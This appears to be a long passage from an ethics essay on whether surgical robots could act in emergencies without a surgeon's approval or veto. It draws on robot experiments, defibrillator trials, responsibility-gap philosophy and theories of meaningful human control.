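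The humanoid robots at UC San Diego might be easier to bring to such patients, since each weighs 27 kg, compared with around 800 kg for a conventional surgical robot. The team reported its operations on animals in *Nature* in 2026. These operations are not evidence of autonomy, although some coverage could suggest it. New Atlas wrote that two humanoids finished one operation "solo", but surgeons steered both machines, so the word can only mean that no human assisted at the table. The operations took longer than usual, and the robots needed recalibration partway through.

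### What people did in the experiments

| Task | Tested on | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching bowel | Synthetic bowel, then four live pigs | Chose the plan, approved the firing of the needle and corrected stitches | Saeidi and colleagues |
| Clipping and cutting around the gallbladder | Eight pig organs outside the body | Loaded clips and changed tools; could correct the robot by voice | Kim and colleagues |
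| Removing the appendix | Four live rabbits | Set each phase and could take over at any moment | Yee and colleagues |
| Sealing cuts in the spleen | One pig organ outside the body | Confirmed the wound and switched the current with a pedal | Fan and colleagues |
| Suctioning blood | Artificial cavity with red fluid | Nothing to start it: the tool moved once the software detected enough flow | Richter and colleagues |

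Only the suction tool started on its own, and it was tested without a patient. The animal trials tested a robot and a person working together, so their results don't show how the robot would have performed alone, which is the evidence the emergency exception needs.

The developers do not seem to be working towards an emergency exception to human control either. Fan and colleagues describe supervised autonomy as a necessary step, though they plan for later versions to switch on the current by themselves. The web page for the gallbladder project, also called *SRT-H* (2025), says autonomous systems should remain easy to interrupt and guide, especially in unexpected situations.

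### Why planned surgery is a poor guide to emergencies

Blood can block a camera-guided robot's view. In the spleen experiment, the software sometimes misclassified an instrument as touching tissue when it was still above a pool of blood. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the training recordings, in which a surgeon usually approached from the side, whereas the robot came down from above. The gallbladder robot performed well when its developers added red dye, which was absent from its training data. This is encouraging, but the organ had no circulation, so the test did not reproduce bleeding that refills the field as fast as the robot clears it.

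This objection is weaker for catheters, because X-rays pass through blood and leaking dye can reveal a rupture, as it did in Goto and colleagues' case.

Tissue also moves during surgery, and it moves differently when something goes wrong. STAR could pause and replan after a shift of 3 mm because the bowel repair could be delayed. The spleen robot made its plan before it started and did not revise it. Richter and colleagues' software is built on the assumption that only fluid and instruments move, and Fan and colleagues point out that a patient's breathing would violate that assumption.

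Abnormal anatomy causes similar trouble. The spleen robot's method relied on the wound being roughly oval and lying across the image on a fairly flat surface, and it did worst where the depth varied. Khanna and colleagues add that even routine operations involve unexpected findings and the after-effects of earlier surgery. They doubt that AI can match a surgeon in handling these, because much of a surgeon's skill is tacit and can't be put into words or numbers. Imitation learning partly addresses this because the robot copies what the surgeon does without needing an explanation, but it can copy only what somebody has recorded.

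Surgical emergencies provide few recordings for training software. Seifi and colleagues note that collections of surgical video favour common procedures and contain few examples of brief phases, which skews the software trained on them. Yee and colleagues got about 200 usable recordings from each rabbit because the surgeon could rehearse the same cut repeatedly, whereas a burst aneurysm provides only one recording. In Ismail and colleagues' series, 2.4% of treatments led to a rupture. At that rate, hospitals would have to record about 35,000 treatments to collect as many ruptures as Yee and colleagues had rehearsals.

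### Whether simulation and narrow tasks can close the gap

Supporters of the exception can reply that it was never meant to cover whole operations. The gallbladder team points out that errors accumulate over a long procedure. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a robot completes a 17-step procedure in 84% of attempts and a three-step procedure in 97%. A robot that only has to inflate a balloon or seal one vessel could therefore be reliable long before one that performs whole operations.

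Engineers can also create emergencies artificially. They can make similar wounds repeatedly in the perfused spleen and simulate thousands of bleeds without harming anybody. Skills learned in simulation sometimes carry over to living tissue. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Long and colleagues in which simulator-trained software pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. *SurgVIL* (2026), which the American health research agency ARPA-H funded, describes a way to train surgical robots from openly available recordings of operations. The method's estimates of instrument positions are off by 6 to 12 mm, according to Yee and colleagues, which is more than the width of the arteries that µSTAR stitched.

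In the rabbit study, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator and built only the best one, which then worked in animals. That design pushed dangerously hard in 19% of simulated attempts but never on the rabbit cadavers, so the simulator overestimated this risk. However, practice on dead tissue added almost nothing once the robot had enough recordings from live animals, and Yee and colleagues conclude that a robot meant to operate on live tissue has to be trained on it. For a ruptured brain aneurysm, that would mean training on patients or on an animal model similar enough to substitute for them.

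They also found that designs that matched the surgeon's recorded movements more closely could be less safe in action. As they let more of the image software adapt to the recordings, its average error fell, but the share of simulated attempts with a dangerous push rose from 6% to 69%. A small early mistake changes what the robot sees next, and comparing its movements with recordings doesn't test how it responds to that change. Any test in which an emergency robot computes its response without carrying it out has the same limitation. To find out whether the robot can seal a leak, researchers would have to let it act on a real bleeding vessel, time it against a surgeon, and measure the blood loss.

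## Medical devices that already act in emergencies without approval

A defibrillator gives the heart an electric shock to end a lethal rhythm, and some models do this without waiting for anyone's approval. Researchers have tested these devices in large trials. No surgical robot has had such a test, so applying this research to surgical robots takes some inference.

The main types of defibrillator differ in how much control they leave to a human. A semi-automatic external defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and prompts a rescuer to press a button, so the shock needs her approval. A fully automatic one shocks without a button press, but the rescuer can still veto the shock by switching the device off or pulling away the pads. With an implanted defibrillator, nobody approves the shock or has a realistic chance to stop it.

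### How an implanted defibrillator works

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart's electrical signals for two conditions. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver and stop pumping blood. In ventricular tachycardia, they beat too fast, which can be fatal, although some patients tolerate it.

*State of the art of ICD programming* describes the settings in PREPARE, a study that began in 2003. With these settings, the device goes through the following steps:

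1. It measures the time between heartbeats and counts those that correspond to a rate of at least 182 a minute.
2. It waits until at least 30 of 40 beats are that fast. At 182 beats a minute, this takes about ten seconds.
3. If the rate is 200 or lower, it checks whether the rhythm comes from the upper chambers, in which case a shock would be a mistake.
4. If the rhythm is regular and no faster than 250 a minute, it first tries antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses that can interrupt the rhythm.
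5. If the dangerous rhythm continues, it charges a capacitor and delivers a shock.

An implantable defibrillator takes a few seconds to charge before it delivers a shock. In the PainFREE Rx II trial, the median charging time was 3.3 seconds, and 34% of the fast tachycardias in the group assigned to shocks ended on their own during charging.

The doctor controls the device in advance by choosing the rates, the waiting times and the order of treatments. The device then selects treatments, but only from a short list she has arranged.

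### What happened when doctors made the devices wait

Doctors originally set ICDs to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death, and accepted more inappropriate shocks as a result, meaning shocks for rhythms other than dangerous ventricular ones. According to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, rhythms from the upper chambers caused more than 80% of these shocks in an earlier trial, MADIT II, and patients who received them had twice the risk of death. Those patients may have had sicker hearts, so the shocks may not explain all of the added risk.

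The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether implantable defibrillators should wait before treating a fast heart rhythm. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to conventional settings or to one of two alternatives. Devices on "high-rate" settings treated only rhythms of at least 200 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds. Devices on "delayed" settings waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute and 12 seconds at 200 to 249.

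*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that both alternative settings seemed better than conventional ones. It gives hazard ratios of 0.21 for inappropriate treatment and 0.45 for death from any cause, or reductions of 79% and 55%. Appropriate treatments also became less common, without any increase in harm. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the results, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), infers that many of the slower tachycardias would have ended without treatment.

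The size of the survival benefit is uncertain. Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, a news report on the trial, notes that few patients died and that the researchers wanted more evidence. The researchers suspected that inappropriate shocks had been damaging the heart muscle. The American College of Cardiology raised the possibility that pacing also does harm, but a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients in *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* linked shocks, but not pacing, to higher mortality. The same review counts three randomised trials in which longer waiting safely reduced unnecessary treatment, and cites combined analyses that found fewer deaths and no increase in fainting. It also cites cases in which devices left a slow tachycardia untreated until the patient developed heart or liver failure.

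Doctors had a plausible reason to want quick shocks, but in these trials many patients did better when the device waited, so the fastest response is not always the most beneficent. A large torn artery is less likely to recover by itself than a fast heart rhythm, so the same delay could be disastrous for a bleeding patient. Researchers should therefore measure how long a surgical robot should wait.

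The trials changed practice. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a Japanese analysis, describes how the recommended threshold for tachycardia rose from 150–170 beats a minute to at least 170, with a 60-second delay or monitoring alone. But many patients already had devices with the older settings. A hospital that introduced an emergency mode would likewise need a way to correct every robot when better evidence arrived.

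ICDs make mistakes even on cautious settings. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose ICDs were set to treat only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. The rate of appropriate treatment was 3.5% a year, and the rate of inappropriate treatment was 2%. Medicine accepts an automatic device that is wrong fairly often when it acts because it acts rarely and can prevent a sudden death.

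Counting correct treatments as lives saved also overstates the benefit. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a 2026 critique of wearable defibrillators, points out that a shock can end a tachycardia that would not have killed the patient. In PREPARE, 9% of patients received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of a control group with conventional settings, and the group with fewer shocks did not faint more often. Counting every leak sealed by an emergency robot as a life saved would create the same problem. Researchers would need to compare deaths and disability among similar patients treated with and without the emergency mode.

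### Pressing the button or leaving it to the machine

External defibrillators offer a more direct test of human approval, because the same software can either wait for a rescuer to press the button or deliver the shock automatically. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) cites an estimate that each minute without treatment lowers survival by a tenth, about twice the loss in the hypothetical aneurysm example.

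Beckers and colleagues gave 236 new medical students a training defibrillator and a manikin. Half used the semi-automatic mode and half the fully automatic one. Students using the automatic mode took 85 seconds on average to deliver a shock, compared with 78 for the others. After a 15-minute lecture, the times fell to 60 and 55 seconds. The automatic mode's built-in three-second delay explains only part of the gap. After the lecture, three students in the automatic group failed to deliver a shock because they looked for a shock button and switched the device off.

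Removing approval therefore saved no time in this experiment, since pressing a button when prompted takes hardly any. The rescuer does not have to judge a plan as a surgeon would. She usually cannot judge the diagnosis, and in this she is like the soldier who fires whenever a light comes on. But she can see whether somebody is touching the patient, so her approval might be useful for that part of the decision.

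*Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers* (2008) compared the safety of fully automatic and semi-automatic defibrillators. In a simulated cardiac arrest, a bystander kept a hand on the manikin's arm while an untrained person used one of the two devices. Both people were clear of the manikin when the shock came in 34% of the 68 automatic cases and 18% of the 82 semi-automatic ones. The researchers suggest that the automatic device's extra instructions helped, and that people using the semi-automatic device paid less attention to the bystander. The study excluded 26 of its 176 participants, and its low safety figures come from a deliberately awkward scenario. Real accidents seem to be rare. *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* (2009) found 29 reports of adverse events from shocks to people other than the patient.

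*Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) gives clearer evidence of what rescuers do in real emergencies. It analysed 1,114 recordings from defibrillators used between 2012 and 2014. The devices recognised 99% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the more pronounced form, and correctly advised no shock for 98% of rhythms that did not need one. They advised 1,091 shocks, 44 of them wrongly, and patients did not receive 59 of the advised shocks.

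The published totals imply that 41 of the 59 missing shocks would have been correct and 18 wrong. The human step therefore prevented 4% of the correct shocks and 41% of the wrong ones. In 33 cases the operator failed to deliver the shock, in 17 somebody removed the device, and in eight the operator pressed the "off" button, which suggests that the difference did not come from good judgement. Blocking the wrong shocks brought little benefit, since only two of the 44 wrong recommendations led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm.

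Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic devices could prevent most of the errors. That is plausible for the undelivered shocks, because 33 of the 59 were failures to deliver. It is less plausible for the wrong recommendations. Operator errors caused 28 of them, and an automatic device that received the same misleading signal would have delivered the shock.

Current guidelines accept both defibrillators that shock automatically and those that require a button press. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) describe both types and express no preference. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support* (Smyth, van Goor and colleagues, 2025) give rescuers the same instructions. Both guidelines tell rescuers to make sure nobody is touching the patient, and both rate the risk of an accidental shock as low. Strong evidence is scarce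 throughout this field. The American Heart Association (2025) gave its highest grade to the evidence behind only 11 of its 760 resuscitation recommendations.

### Why automatic shocks are acceptable

Five features help to explain why doctors and patients accept these devices, but neither automatic type has all five in full.

| Feature | Implanted defibrillator | Fully automatic external defibrillator | Robot that stops bleeding |
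|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow action | Pacing or a shock, in a programmed order | A shock | Yes for inflating a balloon; no for choosing among repairs |
| Well-tested detector | Yes, though false alarms continue | Yes | Not yet |
| Near-certain death without treatment | For fibrillation, but not every tachycardia | For fibrillation | Depends on the vessel and on what the surgeon can do |
| Settings chosen by a clinician | Yes, for each patient | No | Possible |
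| Consent in advance | Yes | No, the patient is unconscious | Possible before a planned operation |

A shock is a narrow action because the device does not have to aim, only send current between electrodes that a person has already placed. A robot's emergency action would be almost as narrow if all it could do was inflate a balloon that the specialist had already positioned beside the aneurysm. But if it had to steer a catheter to an unexpected leak and choose between coils, a stent and a balloon, it would need to interpret the patient's anatomy.

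The ICD also uses pacing before a shock when the rhythm allows it, just as a robot might inflate a temporary balloon before a permanent repair. The dispute about pacing shows that even a milder first step needs testing.

A defibrillator's ability to detect an emergency is harder to copy in a surgical robot. A defibrillator reads one kind of signal, and researchers can check its decision against a recording afterwards. With an external defibrillator, the person who attaches it has also already noticed that somebody has collapsed. About a third of the rhythms in Zijlstra and colleagues' recordings needed a shock. Ruptures occur in perhaps 2.4% of aneurysm treatments, so if a rupture detector had the same accuracy, only about 55% of its alarms would be correct. The example of the external defibrillator therefore supports having a person rather than the robot declare the emergency.

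Mistakes are easier to accept when a patient would otherwise almost certainly die. *Use of the automatic external defibrillator in the Netherlands* (Health Council of the Netherlands, 2002) reported that 12% of people who collapsed in front of others survived to leave hospital, and gave late defibrillation as the main reason resuscitation fails. Resuscitation Council UK tells rescuers that "no greater harm can occur than failing to act" when someone needs resuscitation. A patient whose aneurysm bursts in front of a specialist is also in great danger, but her case is different because the specialist may be able to stop the bleeding by hand.

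The external defibrillator shows that a clinician's choice of settings and the patient's prior consent are not always necessary. When a person collapses at a railway station, no doctor is there to adjust the device. She cannot agree to the shock, and nobody could have asked her beforehand. A patient awaiting aneurysm treatment has both a doctor and time to discuss the emergency mode, so the ICD, which a clinician programs and the patient consents to in advance, is the better guide for that patient's case. What the law requires of that discussion is a separate question.

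### How far the precedent reaches

Supporters of the emergency exception can confidently conclude that medicine does not require a human to approve every life-saving act. The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) also counts against the view that a patient is wronged if no human decides on her treatment at the moment she needs it, since hardly anyone would say that a woman was wronged when her ICD restarted her heart while she slept. If a defender of human control replies that she and her doctor decided when they chose the device and its settings, that concedes that a decision made in advance can be enough, at least for a specific danger and a specific response.

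Opponents can point out that an ICD usually does not take over from a clinician. No cardiologist can follow a patient everywhere and shock her within seconds, so the realistic alternative is a long wait or death. In the bleeding example, the surgeon is already in the room. The difference is not absolute, because doctors have also considered automatic shocks where trained staff are nearby. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* reviews the use of fully automatic external devices for cardiac arrest in hospital. But staff may still need time to reach a patient on a ward, so these devices are a closer precedent for the wounded soldier or the astronaut than for the patient in a well-staffed operating room.

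Defibrillators also give little support for removing the surgeon's veto. A shock is over almost at once, so nobody could usefully interrupt it, and the device can then check the heart's rhythm again. Sealing a vessel may take a minute or more, during which a surgeon could see the catheter enter the wrong branch. The fully automatic external defibrillator, which acts without approval but still has an "off" button, is a closer precedent for a robot sealing a vessel than the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is.

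## Who answers for the outcome when no surgeon approved the act

A surgeon who can stop a robot may have to answer for letting it continue. If she can neither approve nor veto its actions, it is less clear who answers for its mistakes. Suppose a robot is placing coils in a woman's brain aneurysm when the aneurysm bursts. The robot's emergency mode starts at once, but the software misidentifies the source of the bleeding, and the robot seals a healthy branch nearby. The surgeon stops the bleeding by hand. The woman survives, but she has a stroke and can no longer speak.

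Ficuciello and colleagues hold that a surgeon may have to answer for harm that proper supervision of the robot might have prevented. By that standard, she is not to blame for the wrong vessel, because she could not have prevented the mistake. But the standard does not identify who should answer instead. The paper describes the surgeon's duties at levels 0 to 3 in detail but lists none, for her or anyone else, at the new level it proposes.

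The surgeon still has duties before and after the robot acts. She can be at fault if she left the emergency mode on for a patient who was unlikely to bleed, or if she was slow to notice that the robot had blocked the wrong branch. If she chose the patient sensibly and took over promptly, she is not at fault in either of these ways.

People may blame the surgeon even though she did not approve the act. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a 2026 work on crisis technologies, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest a system takes the blame for the wider organisation's failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software rather than surgery, offers a test: if a person lacked the authority to halt an action, the relevant information, the tools to change the action, or the time to intervene, then responsibility has been assigned by proximity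 rather than control. One of its two remedies is to move responsibility to whoever already has those powers. Giving those powers back to the surgeon would defeat the purpose of the emergency mode, so a hospital that uses such a mode has to decide beforehand who answers for it.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody can answer for what a machine does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) summarise his reasoning in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. We can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control. Nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings, so nobody is to blame for what it does. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that no human is responsible for their actions. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007,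 concluding that none of the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself could fairly be held responsible for a war crime.

Matthias's argument is less decisive for the stroke than it looks. Nobody could have predicted that the robot would seal this branch in this woman's brain, but its developers could have predicted that it would sometimes seal the wrong vessel, and trials could have shown roughly how often. If they skipped the trials or hid the results, they are to blame. If they tested the robot well and the emergency mode saves many more patients than it injures, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. This second possibility matters more for the emergency exception, because it would arise even if every premise in the argument for the exception were true.

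Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a responsibility gap can appear even when the machine does not learn. Companies and bureaucracies have long had the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm and no one is clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, and the table shows how each applies to the stroke.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear after the stroke |
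|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | The engineers tested the detector, the hospital followed the instructions and the surgeon could not intervene, so each has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affected | The surgeon can tell the family which vessel the robot sealed, but not why its software chose that vessel |
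| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decision to people entitled to question it | A public hospital bought the software from a company that keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The engineers assumed that surgeons would exclude unusual anatomy, and the surgeons assumed that the software could handle it |

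Filling one gap may leave the others open. Investigators could explain the error completely and still find nobody to blame. The hospital could also satisfy the demand for blame by dismissing a manager, without giving the family an explanation.

Some causes of the gap in moral accountability are easier to remove than others. Software that learned from recordings may be opaque even to its makers, but commercial secrecy is a choice, and a hospital could refuse to buy a robot whose maker will not disclose how it performed in tests. Even if nobody can explain the software, somebody can answer part of the family's question by explaining why the hospital used the emergency mode and why it was on for this patient.

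Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a problem of public accountability in government offices, where automated decisions moved discretion from officials who dealt with citizens in person to programmers and data analysts, whose work few outsiders examine. An emergency mode would shift discretion in surgery in the same way. Whoever sets the threshold for a rupture makes part of the judgement that the surgeon used to make at the table, without ever meeting the patient.

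Active responsibility, unlike the other three, concerns the time before the harm. People can fail in it by not recognising an obligation, like a manager who sincerely believes that side effects are not her business. They can also recognise the obligation but lack the training to fulfil it, or the ability to resist pressure from superiors. This seems the most serious of the four gaps for an emergency mode because it can cause harm, while the other three make harm harder to deal with afterwards.

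### Whether a gap is a reason to refuse the exception

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think they are a problem. The third group disagrees about whether anyone can fill the gaps.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Blame is only one of the ways people hold each other responsible, so on his view responsibility can remain even when there is no culprit. After the stroke, the family can demand an explanation from the hospital, the hospital can require changes from the manufacturer, and a regulator can withdraw the robot.

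Tigard gives a convincing account of what people could do, but whether they will do it depends on the institutions around the robot. A family can demand an explanation only if somebody has a duty to give one and the records needed to construct it. Even if Tigard is right that the responsibility gap is avoidable, a particular hospital may have failed to avoid it.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. Moral choices are often tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something important. People cope by pretending the choice was easy, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it themselves and living with the consequences. Passing it to a machine can spare people part of this burden, but only if they accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

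Surgeons do face such choices. Sometimes the only way to stop a fatal bleed is to close a vessel that also supplies healthy brain, which may save a patient's life but take away her speech. A robot that made this choice might spare the surgeon years of guilt. But the robot in the example mistook the branch for the source of the bleeding, rather than sacrificing it to save the woman's life. Better software could have avoided that error, so it was not tragic in Danaher's sense. His argument therefore covers only some emergency repairs, and after a stroke the family and the hospital would first need to find out whether the robot had made a tragic choice or an avoidable error. Even in a tragic case, somebody has decided in advance how the software should weigh speech against survival, so part of the burden has moved to the designers.

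A third reply compares robots to bridges. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller (2016) point out that a bridge can collapse even when everybody has taken reasonable care, and that society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept autonomous machines on similar terms. The technology must reduce the total risk, the risk to each person involved must be as small as possible, and the tolerance for failure must be as low as is technically feasible. If a machine meets these conditions, there may be nobody to blame for its remaining accidents, and this is not unjust.

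Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object that the reply assumes what is in dispute, since nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a machine whose behaviour is hard to foresee and depends on makers, programmers and users together. The objection has force for surgical robots because no robot has sealed a bleeding vessel in a patient on its own, whereas engineers have long experience of how bridges fail. The demand about individual risk would also be hard to meet for a patient who is very unlikely to bleed, because the emergency mode could increase her risk even if it lowered the average risk across patients.

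Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby (2023), who write about opaque AI in healthcare, think that responsibility gaps are real and morally serious, but that people with a stake in the system can fill them by voluntarily taking some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. They call this "responsibilizing" the gap and think it would make using such AI permissible. After the stroke, the head of the surgical department might tell the family that the emergency mode was her decision and that she will find out what went wrong. This could give the family much of what they want. But this approach depends on goodwill after the event, when lawyers may advise everyone to say nothing, so a hospital would do better to assign the role before anyone is hurt.

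*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) shifts attention from blame to prevention. It describes the task as closing a "control gap", which means building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. Putting prevention first is sensible for the surgical robot, since the woman would rather have kept her speech than learned who was at fault for her stroke. Accountability is still needed, because somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable and defend that decision to the people who bear the risk.

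### How control could survive without approval

The discussion so far has assumed that a robot acting without approval or veto is outside human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* gives a reason to doubt this. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which an action is a person's own when the process that led to it meets two conditions. The process must respond to reasons, which is why we excuse someone acting under a powerful drug. It must also belong to the person, which is why we excuse someone who has been brainwashed. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her own decision, so she cannot blame it for the result.

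Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act and turn the two parts into conditions for control.

**Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For the robot, this includes two requirements:

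- if a vessel were the source of the bleeding, the robot would identify it as the source;
- if the vessel were healthy, the robot would not identify it as the source.

The robot must also act as the relevant people's reasons require. If closing a bleeding vessel would destroy the patient's ability to speak, and a slower method could save both that ability and her life, a robot that met this requirement would use the slower method.

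Good test results do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. A rupture detector could make the same kind of mistake. If surgeons in the training recordings always pulled back the catheter when a vessel burst, the software might learn to recognise that movement instead of the leak.

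The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what its effects may be, and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from tracing responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

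The condition fails if the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' concern, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a hospital, the engineers might know that the detector confuses overlapping vessels while the surgeon who authorised the emergency mode does not.

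Neither condition requires anyone to approve an action at the time. A system can respond to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, not only those of its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a person can be in control without being close to the action in space or time. They mention aircraft collision-avoidance systems, to which pilots defer by default in a split-second emergency. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, personally or through others, that he will be able to do what he ought to do from the cockpit. If he neglects the check and then cannot prevent a collision, he is responsible because of that neglect. If he was blameless, the designers may be responsible, because they have a duty to make such checks possible.

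On this account, a well-designed emergency robot would remain under meaningful human control and suspend only the surgeon's control at the moment of action. The choice between beneficence and control that Ficuciello and colleagues describe would then largely disappear. The account sets a demanding standard, because the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. If an emergency justified giving up control, a hospital might argue that a fairly unreliable robot was good enough for a dying patient, but it could not argue this while claiming that the robot remained under control. Current experimental robots, which have needed frequent human corrections and have rarely had to deal with real bleeding, fall far short of the standard.

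### Whether control requires a chance to intervene

Some authors would reject this conclusion. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that authors who agree on the need for human control often disagree about what makes it meaningful. In the debate on weapons, Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must make a decision shortly before each attack. Roff and Moyes, cited in Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), hold that control over a weapon requires timely human action and the possibility of timely intervention. On either view, a robot that nobody can stop is not under meaningful human control, however carefully people prepared it.

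The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Ficuciello and colleagues define it by what the surgeon can judge and do during the operation, so by their definition a robot that no one can stop is not under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the term to the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. The two groups could agree on every fact about the stroke and still disagree about whether it was under human control.

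A substantive problem also arises if the preparations turn out to be inadequate. Tracking depends on how a system would behave across a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. If the robot sealed the wrong branch because of a rare sensor fault, it may have met the tracking condition in general and failed once. But if it had learned to follow the wrong sign, it never met the condition, and everyone who thought it was under control was mistaken. The surgeon could not have told these situations apart beforehand. With a stop button, she would not have needed to, because in either case she might have seen the catheter enter the wrong branch and stopped the robot.

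*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* warns that a system may track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track their more distant ones. For example, a robot told to stop bleeding might close every vessel in the area, whereas a surgeon who was watching would know that the aim was to save the patient's brain.

The chance to intervene is therefore valuable even if it is not part of the definition of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory supports keeping it in most cases. They count the human operators as part of the system, and a system that includes an attentive surgeon with a stop button can respond to reasons that the software would miss. Removing her veto makes the system less responsive to reasons unless the veto does more harm than good, and judging the veto as a safety measure involves much the same test.

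Meeting both conditions would also not show that the emergency mode was justified. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. If a hospital used the emergency mode mainly to employ fewer surgeons, the robot would be tracking the hospital's reasons, and the managers would be responsible for the strokes that resulted.

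### What could replace the surgeon's approval

Surgery has few rules for arranging control in advance. Calvert found that nobody had yet developed an explicit framework for meaningful human control in healthcare, because a human has always clearly been in charge. Haltaufderheide and colleagues identified responsibility and control as one of seven main themes in the ethics of robotic surgery, but their review excluded work that discussed only hypothetical systems such as fully autonomous robots.

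Several arrangements could partly replace the surgeon's approval. Calvert proposes a general framework, drawn largely from work on weapons and automated driving, that distinguishes "proximal" control, by those close to the machine's operation, from "distal" control, by designers, trainers, regulators and society. Whoever applies it first identifies every person and organisation that can influence the machine, then asks what each one knows and can do. The framework also provides for back-ups in case control fails, which earlier theory had left out. It is conceptual and derived from the literature, so it can help identify missing controls but provides no evidence that a particular set of them is sufficient.

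*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, drawn up before deployment so that moral and legal responsibility remains possible. A surgical version could name the people who authorise the task: an engineer who vouches for the detector, a senior surgeon who decides which emergencies qualify, and the treating surgeon who switches on the mode for a particular patient. To meet the tracing condition, at least one of them would have to understand the robot's limits and accept that she will answer for its actions. There would then be someone to question after a stroke, and that person would have a reason to be careful beforehand.

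An advance signature cannot supply a judgement about what is happening when the vessel bursts. It can also become a formality, and then the hospital has only moved an empty approval to an earlier date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests checking for this by interviewing the people involved about who controls what. If their answers conflict, they do not share an understanding of who is responsible. The paper cites interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, which revealed gaps between what the drivers expected and what the cars did. A hospital could hold such interviews before it first enables the emergency mode.

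Calvert describes "boxed autonomy", a policy from Amoroso and Tamburrini's work on weapons. Under this policy, a person confines the system to an operational box. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* similarly gives people control over a drone's purpose, its boundaries and the morally significant classifications it makes, but leaves individual movements to the machine. Before the operation, the surgeon could set a fixed limit by marking the aneurysm on the image and forbidding the robot to close anything else. If the limit had worked, the woman would not have had the stroke.

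Limits restore much of the surgeon's control over where the robot acts. They also make tracking easier, because the robot meets fewer kinds of situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about automated cars, which may be easier to control in lanes without cyclists and pedestrians. But a boundary fails if the robot misjudges its own position, and the error that led it to the wrong branch might also lead it to judge that branch to be inside the boundary. A tight boundary also prevents the robot from helping when an unexpected vessel bursts, which is where the case for the exception is strongest.

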